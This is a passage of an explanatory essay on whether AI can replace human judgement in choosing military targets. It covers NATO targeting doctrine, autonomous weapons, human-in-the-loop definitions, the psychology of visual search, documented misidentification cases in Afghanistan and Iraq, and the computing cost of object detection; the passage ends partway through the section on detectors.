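# Can AI Replace Human Judgement in Choosing Military Targets?

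## What does choosing a target involve, and what does the sniper argument claim?

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, in what order and with which weapon. For most of history, people did all of it. Since 1980, warships have carried guns that automatically find and shoot down incoming missiles, and over the past decade armed forces have begun using artificial intelligence (AI) to search video, satellite images and communications data for things to attack. Soldiers, lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about how much of the choosing a machine can take over. One argument for keeping people in charge is that a person looking over a landscape picks out the few things that matter almost at once, whereas a machine would have to examine everything in view and would take too long.

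### A sniper, a spotter and a town

In a hypothetical case, a sniper and a spotter are on a hillside above a town of 20,000 people. An armed group has been firing rockets from somewhere among the houses, and the pair have orders to shoot the launcher's crew if they find it. Anything the sniper could fire at is a candidate, including a water tank, a dog, a curtain, the baker and any of several thousand parked vehicles. Neither man even considers the water tank. After twenty minutes the spotter notices a flatbed truck with something long under a tarpaulin. This is detection, which means only that something of possible interest is there. The pair keep watching until two men pull the tarpaulin back and start to raise a launch rail. The sniper and spotter can now establish, before anyone fires, that these are the men their orders describe, a step soldiers call positive identification. Target selection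 is the whole process of narrowing the many candidates to the one or two that somebody has approved for attack.

The spotter can pass over a truck that carries a launcher, which is a miss, or report a launcher when the truck carries drainpipes, which is a false alarm. A spotter of given skill can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. Someone who reports every long shape under a tarpaulin will miss few launchers but mistake many drainpipes for launchers. Reducing both errors requires sharper eyes, a better telescope or a longer look.

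### The argument, step by step

Laid out as premises and conclusions, the sniper argument goes like this:

1. The sniper's field of view contains millions of candidates.
2. Human perception cuts them to a few before the sniper makes any deliberate choice.
3. A machine must evaluate each candidate.
4. A machine that did so as selectively as the sniper would take too long to be useful.
5. Therefore a machine cannot replace the sniper in choosing targets.
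6. Therefore a human must stay in the loop.

The sniper argument is a reconstruction of an intuition and should not be attributed to any particular writer. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, tells a sniper story in *Army of None*, but his encounter in Afghanistan was about whether to shoot someone the snipers had already seen.

Published defences of the conclusion can rest on other grounds. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, lists lessons from research on AI in targeting. It says, on moral grounds, that AI must be a tool and not a substitute for the warfighter's judgement. It also counts data processing and faster decisions among AI's "undeniable" advantages, which is nearly the reverse of steps 3 and 4. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgement from a 27-hour firefight in the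 mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, and its title admits human error. So someone can want a person in charge of every attack and still accept that machines search quickly and that people sometimes pick the wrong target.

The premise about perception has a longer history. *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects* (Irwin, 2024), a history of the CIA's mid-century work on automatic target recognition, begins with the psychologist James J. Gibson. He studied perception for the US military during the Second World War and developed a usable concept of a target. Gibson thought that recognising an object depends on the viewer's sense of relation to it, both in space and in feeling. On that view, the launcher stands out to the spotter partly because it threatens people he cares about, and a machine to which nothing matters would lack the feeling that helps him pick it out. But Irwin presents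 Gibson's work as the start of the automation of target recognition, so it is awkward support for anyone who thinks the skill must stay with people.

The argument works only if selectivity amounts to judgement and a human in the loop is the one who supplies that judgement. Neither condition appears in the six steps.

Equating selectivity with judgement is doubtful. Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that selecting, in the ordinary sense, requires alternatives, criteria for telling them apart and a decision to prefer some over others. By that test, the sniper never selected against the water tank, because it never came up as an alternative. A device can also be extremely selective without any judgement. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon is wide enough to cover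 landmines. A pressure mine responds only to the weight on top of it, and it will kill a child as readily as a soldier. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that a trained sniper's perception is different, because years of experience have shaped what the sniper notices, so it delivers the result of earlier judgement. But if the judgement happened during training, the defender must then show that no machine's training could do the same job.

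### Millions of what?

The number in the first step could refer to regions of an image, people and objects in an area, or records in a database, and each would make it a different problem.

A spotter's telescope might feed a camera whose pictures are 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. A simple search program could slide a window of 64 by 64 pixels across each picture, one pixel at a time, and test whether the window holds a truck at each of about 11.6 million positions. There may be only forty trucks in the picture, and a truck 40 pixels long and 20 high fits wholly inside 1,125 different windows. Nearly all the windows are overlapping views of the same walls and roofs. Checking the same wall twice doesn't kill anyone, but it adds computing, which is the difficulty here and which shrinks if the programmer finds a way to avoid repeating work on the overlaps.

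The count is different for people and objects. The town has 20,000 residents, and adding every vehicle, shed and doorway still leaves the total well short of a million. Reaching a million would require watching a large city or a province. These candidates are separate things that move, go indoors and look alike, and a mistake about one of them can kill somebody. Accuracy is a bigger worry than speed. If a province holds a million vehicles and a dozen launchers, even a machine that is rarely wrong has a very large number of chances to mistake a harmless van for a launcher.

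An analyst has to work out which records belong together and whether they are still true. A phone produces thousands of records, several may concern the same man under different names, and a record can go out of date, as when a family moves into a house that a militia left two years ago. But the analyst often has plenty of time. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), by the London defence think tank RUSI, cites reports that American forces carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of Operation Epic Fury, or about one every 48 seconds. RUSI argues that this pace was possible only because the Americans had collated decades of data points beforehand. A search through those records could have taken months before the first strike.

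The sniper argument reaches the millions by counting image regions, since no one on a hillside can see a million people, but it is serious because it is about people. Anyone who moves from regions to people without saying so has changed the subject. This weakens the step about time most, because a computation that is slow for one kind of "millions" may be trivial for another, or may not need to be done quickly.

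### How an armed force narrows the field

A real sniper does not begin with millions of candidates in any of these senses, because other people have spent weeks narrowing them down. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how NATO doctrine organises this work in the joint targeting cycle. The launcher in the town can illustrate the cycle.

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political governing body, sets the outermost limit by deciding which sets of targets military staff may develop. Some sensitive ones need extra approval at the strategic or national level before planning continues. If the Council permits work on rocket forces, for example, the commander issues guidance and intelligence staff look for things that fit it. They record what each one is, where it is and what it does, then assess how much it matters to the enemy. If a warehouse full of rockets meets these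 standards, it goes on the Candidate Target List.

Being on that list permits nothing yet. Analysts check whether the intelligence behind the entry is accurate and current. A formal validation review then asks whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement, the orders that say when troops may use force. According to the outcome, the warehouse goes on a Joint Target List, a Restricted Target List or a No-Strike List. Staff rank what remains against the commander's aims, consider which weapons could do the job, and assess whether the expected harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. Even the alliance's public messaging and a gender analysis come in as criteria. What survives goes on the Joint Prioritized Target List, which headquarters hands to the units that will carry out the attacks. Those units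 must still obtain positive identification before they fire, by eye or by electronic means. (Lawyers speak of target verification, the duty to do everything feasible to check that a target is one the law allows them to attack.)

Sari concludes that selection has no single decision point. If that is right, the second step of the sniper argument overstates the role of perception. The rocket crew stands out to the spotter because somebody told him to look for one. Without orders, rules and a war, the town would contain no targets for him, however good his eyesight. An engineer could also build the same orders into a machine before it looks at anything, so it is less obvious that the machine has to start from everything in view.

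NATO calls this full six-phase process deliberate targeting and uses it for targets that planners know to exist in the area. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up too late for that process, such as a launcher that staff knew of but could not locate in time, had identified but left out of the plan, or never expected. The truck on the hillside is a dynamic target. Troops then work through a shorter sequence: find, fix (establish the location), track, target, engage, exploit, assess. They apply the same kinds of criteria, but less formally and in much less time, and they may know less about the target when they attack.

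The worry about time in step 4 applies to the truck but hardly to the warehouse. If staff will discuss a target for a week, a search that runs overnight is fast enough. Some military planners also complain that people are too slow. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, describes NATO as unable to handle large volumes of data quickly or attack hundreds of targets a day, and proposes digitisation that could raise capacity more than tenfold without more staff. RUSI quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets per day, or one every 29 seconds around the clock.

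### Software that advises and weapons that fire

People could in principle hand each activity in the cycle to a machine, and Sari finds automated tools at every stage from discovery to execution, though no existing system automates the whole process. Most of these tools are decision-support systems. They give people assessments, predictions and recommendations but apply no force themselves, and at least one human decision comes between their output and an explosion. The US military's Project Maven, for example, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery and passes the results to analysts.

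The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further input from an operator. A United Nations expert group in Geneva agreed on similar wording for lethal systems in 2026. Phalanx, the American naval gun that entered service in 1980, searches for, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles with no operator input during the engagement. Lundgren and Wood find the definition too broad for most purposes and prefer to ask which of a weapon's functions are autonomous. They think a machine that follows a truck after a person has identified it raises fewer worries than one that finds the truck by itself.

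Even these weapons rely on people to give them a target profile, a description of a class of targets, which the weapon compares with what it senses. Sari's shorter piece for the Lieber Institute, *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), describes how the Israeli Harpy does this. Its operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, scans for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of signals from hostile air defences, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off the attack.

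The Harpy never evaluates the baker or the water tank, because its receiver doesn't register them. The claim that a machine must evaluate each candidate is therefore false of at least one weapon in service, whose sensor narrows the candidates before any comparison takes place. It is less clear how far this applies to the town, because a rocket crew doesn't give off an identifying signal as a radar does. A machine given a profile for launchers would still have to determine whether the shape in front of its sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

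### What a human in the loop would add

The last step of the argument depends on what "in the loop" means. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), a mathematical treatment of shared control, gives usable definitions. An automated module classifies each entity as target or noise, and it can mistake either for the other. With a human in the loop, an attack goes ahead only if the person authorises it. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless the person stops it. With humans out of the loop, or off it, people take no part after activation. Nathan Wood, Lundgren's co-author, argues that armed forces can use even weapons of this last kind responsibly if people set limits on targets and operations beforehand.

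The difference matters when the operator does nothing. If the operator's attention lapses for a minute, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, and the result may be a miss in which the launcher drives away. A weapon with a human on the loop fires anyway, so if the module has mistaken drainpipes for a launcher, the false alarm leads to an attack.

Writers do not always distinguish the terms. The Modern War Institute wants commanders to be the "final arbiters of lethal force" and calls this human-on-the-loop decision-making, but a commander who can only veto an attack is not its final arbiter if he has no time to stop it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them. The American definition counts such supervised weapons as autonomous.

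The monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute produced *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional but technically realistic account of an attack. As on the hillside, an armed force watches a town from which its enemy has launched attacks. Algorithms scan satellite images of the town for a month and flag twelve sites of unusual activity, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. People join the selection after that, when they have twelve sites to consider and no particular reason to look at the rest of the town.

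On the hillside the human narrows the field and then decides, whereas in the Airwars story the machine narrows the field and the human decides only about what is left. If the sniper argument is right that the valuable part of human targeting happens in perception, before any deliberate choice, then a person who only approves or refuses targets comes in after that part is over. Steps 1 to 5 would therefore support keeping people in the search, but would not by themselves support having a human approver at the end of an automated one. A defender can reply that the approver still uses perception on each of the twelve images and may well spot the drainpipes, which is possible given a clear picture and enough time. But nothing on the approver's screen would reveal a launcher at a thirteenth site that the algorithms missed.

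Several recent writers doubt that a person in this position contributes much. *Humanwashing* (2026) recommends asking what effect the human has whenever someone mentions a human in the loop, and uses the term "humanwashing" for decisions in which that effect is not evident. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) addresses the objection that it is enough for a human to make the final decision on targets. It examines AI agents built on language models, which sift data and make choices at every step on the way to a target, and concludes that people cannot oversee all of that in real time. A review from PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, of a book by Anthony King on AI in war argues that when targets come fast enough, the human's role shrinks to approving what the algorithm has already selected.

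## How does a person narrow a scene to a few targets, and how often wrongly?

The second step of the sniper argument is that perception cuts the candidates to a few before any deliberate choice. This is close to what psychologists have found in laboratory studies of visual search, which includes tasks such as looking for a fork on a dinner table or a tumour in a scan. But their findings give the argument only limited support, because people search quickly by leaving most of the scene unexamined, and so they overlook some things and misidentify others.

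### From a glance to a truck

The spotter on the hillside sees only a small part of the town sharply at any moment. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how fast people take in and use information, explains that the eye's resolution for detail and colour drops off drastically a few degrees from the centre of gaze. The whole town seems sharp to him because each part is sharp when he looks at it. Anyone can check the drop-off by staring at one letter in a line of print and counting how many letters on either side are still legible.

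The spotter has to move his eyes and attention to find the truck, and he can't move them everywhere. Wolfe and Horowitz (2017) estimate that people can attend to perhaps 20 to 50 items a second. A city street easily holds 1,000 objects, counting every window, tyre and door handle, so someone who checked them one at a time for a street sign could need 20 to 50 seconds. People routinely find the sign in a fraction of that time. At the same rate, the spotter would need about three days to a week, without sleep, to check the 11.6 million window positions in the picture from his telescope. A person who had to evaluate every candidate would therefore fail the test applied to machines in the sniper argument.

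The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues proposed an explanation called Guided Search in 1989, and he has revised it several times since. In the current version, *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021), a search begins with an impression of the whole scene, known as its gist, which doesn't depend on recognising any particular object. The spotter takes in flat roofs, a main road and some open ground to the east before he identifies a single vehicle.

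People grasp the gist of a scene very quickly. In experiments that Wolfe and Horowitz describe, researchers flashed a scene for 50 to 75 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), then let people search it through a small window that moved with their gaze. The glimpse guided their eyes even when the target was missing from it. But when people could see the whole scene during the search, the glimpse influenced only their first couple of eye movements.

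In a related 1996 experiment, Simon Thorpe and colleagues briefly showed people photographs they had never seen and asked whether each contained an animal. Electrical activity at the scalp differed between animal and non-animal pictures well before anyone could press a button. This is good evidence that the brain can sort a picture into a broad category very quickly. It is much weaker evidence about snipers, because a photographer had already chosen what to point the camera at and the viewers had only one simple question to answer. Finding a small truck in a large town and working out who is standing beside it both take longer.

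After the gist comes a bottleneck. The visual system registers simple features such as colour, motion, orientation and size across the whole view at once, but recognising an object means joining its features together, which requires attention, and attention can deal with only one or a few items at a time. What determines the order is a priority map, the brain's running estimate of where it is worth attending next. Wolfe lists five influences on it:

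- how much an item differs from its surroundings, as a red car does among white ones;
- how far it shares features with what the person is looking for;
- the layout and meaning of the scene, which is why nobody looks for trucks on a roof;
- what the person has recently searched for and found;
- what has brought a reward in the past.

The first of these has attracted the most computer modelling, but it predicts poorly where people look when they have a goal. If it alone guided their eyes, someone looking for a cat in a bedroom would waste time on all the shiny objects. *Terms of debate*, which proposes common definitions for the field, therefore reserves "salience map" for what stands out by its appearance alone and uses "priority map" for one that also reflects the person's task and history.

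Attention goes to the most active place on the map about 20 times a second, while the eyes move three or four times a second. Recognising an item takes more than 150 milliseconds, which is longer than the interval between selections, so Wolfe infers that people process several items at once, starting each at a different moment. The spotter compares each item with a detailed description in memory to decide whether it is a launcher. He also needs a rough description, such as "long and on a flatbed", to steer his attention. People can keep as many as 100 detailed descriptions ready. If nothing matches, a signal to quit builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the spotter gives up or moves on.

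Much of the evidence comes from experiments that measure how much longer people take to decide whether a target is on a screen as the number of items grows. If the target differs from everything else in some simple feature, each extra item adds about one millisecond. If it is a digital-clock 2 among 5s, each extra item adds 43 milliseconds when the 2 is there and 95 when it isn't. Telling people that the 2 is purple, when half of the items are green, should halve the added time because they can ignore the green ones. When details are so small or crowded that people must look directly at each item, establishing that no target is present takes 250 to 350 milliseconds per item. Telling launchers from drainpipes at long range is probably more like this last case than like finding a red car among white ones.

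Brain recordings are consistent with this. In *Guided visual search is associated with target boosting and distractor suppression*, people looked for a letter T among Ls in two colours. When they knew the T's colour beforehand, early visual areas of the brain became more responsive to that colour and less to the other after about 200 milliseconds. The filtering does begin early, as in the sniper argument, but it depends on what the searcher was told to look for.

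Wolfe and Horowitz use the term "effective set size" for the number of things a person treats as possible targets during a task. When someone is looking for the biggest flower in a garden, the set includes every bloom on a rose bush, but when they are looking for a person, it includes none of them. The spotter's effective set for a truck-borne launcher might be the forty trucks in view, without the water tank ever being included. People therefore don't find targets by rapidly rejecting millions of candidates one by one, and this account gives no reason to require a machine to do so.

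### Danger does not stand out by itself

The evidence is mostly against the idea that things catch the eye because they are threatening. If they did, Gibson's idea that a person recognises a target partly through feeling would give the sniper a special advantage. Wolfe and Horowitz count only about two dozen attributes that can guide attention. Colour, motion, orientation and size are beyond doubt, but they list threat among those that probably don't guide it. In the research they cite, experimenters made certain stimuli threatening by pairing them with electric shocks, and this did not seem to guide search.

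Angry faces have been a harder case. In one typical experiment, people took 64 milliseconds per item to find a hostile face and 82 to find a peaceful one. Even 64 milliseconds per item is much slower than a search for a red car among white ones. An angry face might also hold attention for longer once a person has noticed it, which would slow searches through angry crowds without helping anyone find a single angry face. The reviewers caution that failing to find an effect is weak evidence, and that better experiments have changed their list before. A mild shock in a laboratory is also a poor substitute for the threat of rocket fire on one's friends.

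What people value indirectly affects where they look, through features they have learned to associate with it. If an experimenter pays people more for finding red items than green ones, they keep attending to red things when the colour no longer matters, and researchers have seen such effects half a year later. A spotter whose friends have died in rocket attacks may likewise find his eyes drawn to flatbed lorries, because he has learned that launchers travel on them. But his eyes would be drawn just as readily to a lorry carrying drainpipes, so he would still have to establish whether a particular flatbed carries a launcher.

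### What training and a spotter add

Training probably cannot teach a person to see "hostile" as directly as he sees red. Adults have had decades of practice with letters, yet according to Wolfe and Horowitz the category "letter" probably doesn't guide attention. Experience can still improve the searcher's description of the target and his knowledge of where to look. Just as a regular visitor to a friend's kitchen knows that the toaster is next to the coffee maker, an experienced spotter might know that a rocket crew likes open sky overhead and a quick road out. Seeing a target's features also makes people more sensitive to them when they appear again, and this effect can last at least a week.

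All this supports the defender's reply in the previous section that a trained sniper's perception contains earlier judgement, but it also means the perception is only as good as that judgement. If the crew has learned to launch from under a market awning, a spotter who relies on his experience will look in the wrong part of town.

There is some evidence that a second person helps. According to *What Makes Joint Visual Search Efficient?*, partners who look for the same target search more efficiently across a range of tasks, apparently because each gives less weight to distractions, although searching together sometimes hinders them instead. If the sniper and the spotter each missed one launcher in five, and their errors were independent, together they would miss only one in 25. But they share a hillside, orders and an idea of what a launcher looks like, so whatever fools one has a good chance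 of fooling the other. If either man's report is enough to start an attack, the pair will also raise more false alarms than one man would.

### Why a description makes search possible

Everything so far assumes that the spotter knows roughly what he is looking for. In *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* (1989), John Tsotsos compared visual search with and without knowledge of the target. In the bottom-up version, the searcher must find part of an image that passes a test, but may not use any knowledge of the target to decide where to look. Tsotsos proved that this problem is NP-complete in the size of the image, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the image grows. In the task-directed version, knowledge of the target guides the search, and the time needed grows in proportion to the number of items on display.

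The difficulty comes from not knowing which parts of the image belong together. Tsotsos's *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (2017) gives the example of finding a hexagon in a sky full of stars, where any subset of the stars might form it. Twenty stars have about a million subsets, and a hundred stars have more than 10<sup>30</sup>. An image with P points has 2<sup>P</sup> subsets, so for a picture just 100 points wide and 100 high, the number of subsets has more than 3,000 digits, far too many for any brain or computer to work through.

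Tsotsos then works out how a visual system could avoid checking every subset. His simple starting estimate of the worst case is P<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>P</sup> × 2<sup>M</sup>, where P<sup>2</sup> is the cost of matching, 2<sup>P</sup> the number of subsets and M the number of kinds of feature, such as colour and texture. Most objects occupy one patch of the view, so the system can consider only compact regions of every size at every position. That replaces 2<sup>P</sup> with roughly P<sup>1.5</sup>, or about a million regions for the tiny picture. Using only the M′ features that matter for the task brings the total down to P<sup>3.5</sup> × 2<sup>M′</sup>. Starting with a coarse copy of the picture reduces P itself, and attending to one region at a time reduces the work further.

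A system built with these savings no longer solves every case well. It will find a truck quickly, because the truck is all in one place, but it will be slow to find a constellation, or eight men working together while scattered through a crowd. For the slow cases, *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* proposes that the brain tries one strategy after another, each requiring more computation than the last.

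Kube (1991), in *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*, soon pointed out that the problem, as defined in the proof, had solutions that avoided exponential growth in computation. Tsotsos agreed that these solutions were valid, but replied that they relied on elements with no counterpart in the brain and ran at speeds unlike a person's. In 2017 he called this approach "admittedly a non-standard use of complexity theory", since it rejects methods for being biologically implausible.

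That concession matters a good deal for the sniper argument because a weapon or a computer need not be biologically plausible, so a method that no brain could use may suit it well. Even if the proof held for every method, it would count only against a searcher that knows nothing of its target, and no armed force would send one out. The target profile in a Harpy narrows its receiver's search, as orders narrow the spotter's. Tsotsos's result gives no reason to expect a machine with a profile to fail at searching a photograph. The next section covers how well such machines do in practice.

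### A billion bits in, ten bits out

Zheng and Meister estimate that the human senses gather about a billion bits of information a second, while people act on about ten. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A defender of human judgement might also cite this ratio, 100 million to one, as evidence of how powerfully people filter information.

The input figure comes mainly from the eye. A single cone, the kind of cell that responds to colour and bright light, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and one eye has six million of them, which gives 1.6 billion. The retina compresses the signal before it leaves the eye. About a million nerve fibres connect the eye to the brain, and if each fires 50 times a second at two bits a time, they carry at most 100 million bits. Nine-tenths or more of the reduction in bits therefore happens before anything reaches the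 brain, let alone anything that one could call judgement. (A factor of ten million still remains to be explained.)

A person's rate of output is measured by how many different actions they could have taken in a given time. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which gives the typist a rate of ten bits a second. Blindfold Rubik's cube competitions make it possible to measure looking separately from moving, because competitors inspect the cube before putting on the blindfold. One record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. People memorising packs of cards reach 18 bits a second, and a professional player of the computer game StarCraft reaches ten. Rates are higher for reading, at 28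 to 45 bits a second, and for recognising objects, at 30 to 50 over half a second. "About ten" is therefore a rough figure, and it may be several times too low for recognising objects, the task nearest to the spotter's.

The output figure in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on connecting brains to computers, counts only the differences in behaviour that change the result of the task. Striking a key harder adds nothing, for example, because the text stays the same. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate also omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument pretty convincing for conscious tasks.

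But the ratio is no better a measure of judgement than the landmine's selectivity was. Suppose a buzzer is connected to a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, each with 12 million pixels of 24 bits. The camera produces 8.6 billion bits a second. If the buzzer gives one yes-or-no answer a second about whether anything in the picture has changed, the device's ratio of input to output is more than 80 times the human ratio.

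A person limited to ten bits a second can still pick one thing out of millions. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the remaining possibilities, so 24 questions are enough to single out one of the 11.6 million window positions. At ten bits a second, the spotter could indicate that position in less than three seconds. Zheng and Meister make the same point with the game of Twenty Questions, in which 20 answers are enough to identify one of about a million things. Gist and guidance work in roughly the same way, eliminating many alternatives together when they rule out every roof in town.

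### What the filter loses

A search that ignores most of the scene will sometimes miss the target. In Wolfe's account, the threshold for giving up a search adjusts with feedback from earlier ones, so a spotter who has examined 300 trucks, all of them innocent, learns to look less carefully. Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this in 2005 by having people search images for targets that appeared in either half of the trials or only a few. People missed a far larger share of the targets when they were rare. Launchers in a town are rarer than any target a psychologist can conveniently test, since an experiment needs enough targets to count the misses.

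Zheng and Meister also mention "inattentional blindness", the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Wolfe showed in 2013 that experts experience it too. They asked radiologists to look for small nodules in lung scans and inserted a picture of a gorilla into one set. Most of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that many of those had looked straight at it.

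The spotter can miss a reason not to fire in the same way. A child beside the truck or a wedding procession coming round the corner doesn't fit the description "long and on a flatbed". The more closely he attends to the launcher's features, the more easily he may overlook them.

People also see targets that aren't there. *Computer Graphics-Based Target Detection for Synthetic Soldiers*, by Darken and Jones, describes an experiment in which 22 people, 17 of them in the military, searched 36 computer-generated scenes for a figure in desert camouflage. The figure stood, crouched or lay prone in varying light and fog, and in two scenes nobody could see it. Participants had unlimited time and could press a key to say that they couldn't find anyone. Even so, slightly over 10% of responses were false alarms, and on one scene the rate was 36%, or about eight of the 22 people.

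Those percentages shouldn't be applied to a battlefield. Darken and Jones wanted simulated soldiers that see about as well as human players do, and they picked scenes that looked interesting or tricky for their software. Nobody was shooting at the participants, and a wrong click hurt no one. But the participants weren't under time pressure, the usual excuse for such mistakes, and they still pointed at empty scenery.

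Psychologists have used a simple video game to study the decision to fire on its own. A man appears on the screen holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, and the player must quickly press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Joshua Correll and colleagues reported in 2002 that players were more likely to shoot an unarmed man by mistake if he was black than if he was white. When Correll's group later tested police officers in Denver, the officers' reaction times showed a similar bias, but their decisions were much less biased than those of other local people. Training or experience may therefore help a person to override a first impression without removing it. The game leaves out the search, and a sniper usually has longer to decide, but in both cases expectations about who is dangerous can affect what people take an object to be.

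### Mistaken identity in combat

The best evidence about real attacks comes largely from Larry Lewis, who spent years analysing American operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. His 2018 study for CNA, a US research organisation that works for the military, found that about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which troops aimed at and hit civilians they had mistaken for fighters. Most of the rest were collateral damage, in which an attack on a real target also harmed civilians nearby.

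In one case, on 12 February 2010, a bomb struck an Afghan army vehicle and gunmen in a nearby compound opened fire. American snipers helped deal with the gunmen, and a few minutes later they saw a man in a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. He climbed out still carrying it, and they killed him. The Afghan police officers with the sniper team then realised that he was a local farmer.

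In Kunar province the following year, soldiers at a mountain observation post watched four people who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on the opposite ridge. Enemy fighters had attacked the post every day for a week and had used a position near that spot before. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others, all between 6 and 17 years old. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and were using their headscarves to carry it.

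Almost all the cues that make human search fast were misleading on that ridge. It was a likely place for fighters, recent experience gave reason to expect them, and the sickle was shaped like a weapon. Detection was correct, since there were people there with metal objects, but positive identification failed.

Gary Beckett, a retired F-15 pilot who served in both wars, describes the same difficulty in AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow*. He recalls seeing people with something over their shoulder and finding it hard to tell a rocket-propelled grenade from a farming tool. Better equipment can reduce this kind of error. JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, recommends sniper scopes and other long-range optics for telling long-handled tools from weapons. It also finds that misidentification often began with perceived hostile intent, when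 troops fired because somebody's behaviour looked threatening. Better optics are less useful in those cases because a clearer view of a man digging beside a road doesn't show why he is digging.

More time doesn't always help either. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone followed two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped for the passengers to pray, and ended up 12 kilometres from the American troops they were supposedly about to attack. Imagery analysts watching the video correctly told the Predator crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground, who had to make the decision, never heard this. Helicopters fired on the convoy, killing or wounding 23 civilians. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they noticed people in brightly coloured clothing and thought they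 might be women.

Sometimes a person notices the decisive clue but explains it away. Near Basra in 2003, two American A-10 pilots saw orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was one of the panels that identified allied vehicles. Their controller said that no friendly forces were near, so the pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find. The vehicles were British, and the attack killed one soldier and wounded four. CNA reports that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17%) during major combat in Iraq that year. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also attributes American strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021 partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous facts as support for existing beliefs.

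### The standard a machine would have to meet

"About half" is the share of civilian casualties due to misidentification, not the share of attacks in which soldiers choose the wrong person. Calculating that error rate requires the total number of attacks. Suppose that mistaken identity led to 20 wrongful attacks in some period. The force picked the wrong people 10% of the time if it made 200 attacks altogether, and 0.1% of the time if it made 20,000. Misidentification could account for half of civilian casualties in either case.

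Sources also differ on what the figure measures. Lewis's 2018 study gives it as half of casualties, whereas Crootof quotes experts who give it as half of the incidents in which civilians were harmed. These shares could easily differ, because an air strike tends to harm more people at once than a rifle does. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies 12 pathways that led to more than 2,000 real incidents, but it can't show how often such mistakes happen because it doesn't count the operations that avoided them.

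CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* comes closer to measuring how often people choose targets wrongly. It uses a rate of civilian harm, the number of strikes that harmed civilians divided by all strikes. This rate combines misidentification with collateral damage, and it leaves out cases where a soldier looked at a farmer with a spade and rightly held fire. Calculating how often people raise false alarms would require counting those cases. The records are also incomplete. According to JCOA, reliable numbers for Afghanistan begin only in 2009, the eighth year of the war.

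The records show that human performance depends heavily on how a force organises its work. In Iraq, American troops at checkpoints and in convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005, often by firing at drivers who seemed threatening but were still much farther away than self-defence required. The number fell significantly after commanders changed the procedures. In Afghanistan, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year after new rules for air strikes and checkpoints, among other measures. CNA found that operations also became less likely to harm civilians wherever it could measure the rate. It credits changes that left troops with fewer decisions to make on the spot, such as studying normal daily life in an area beforehand. The changes did not appear to make the missions less effective or the troops less safe.

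A machine that beat the soldiers of 2008 might not beat those of 2010, so a fair test would compare it with well-prepared people who have good optics and the same time to look. CNA recommends that governments compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people or things. That comparison would not measure how often people or machines miss real targets. Armies investigate some of the cases in which they shoot farmers by mistake, but nobody records the launchers that a patrol looked at and failed to see.

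## Can a machine search the same scene at useful speed?

People looking for a truck in a town skip most of the town. Steps 3 and 4 of the sniper argument assume that a machine can't do this, so it must evaluate every candidate and will take too long. Engineers faced the same problem when they began writing object detectors, programs that find and label things in pictures. By 2015 they had several ways around it, and the fastest current detectors need only a few thousandths of a second per picture. These detectors do much less well at finding distant objects or enemies who are trying to hide.

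### A quarter of a trillion rectangles

A detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it finds and attaches a label and a confidence score. The most obvious way to find a truck would be to test every possible box. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, a box can start and end at any of 1,000 columns, which gives 1,000 × 1,001 ÷ 2 = 500,500 choices. There are as many choices of rows, so the picture contains 500,500 × 500,500 boxes, or about 250 billion. A program that tested a million boxes a second would need almost three days.

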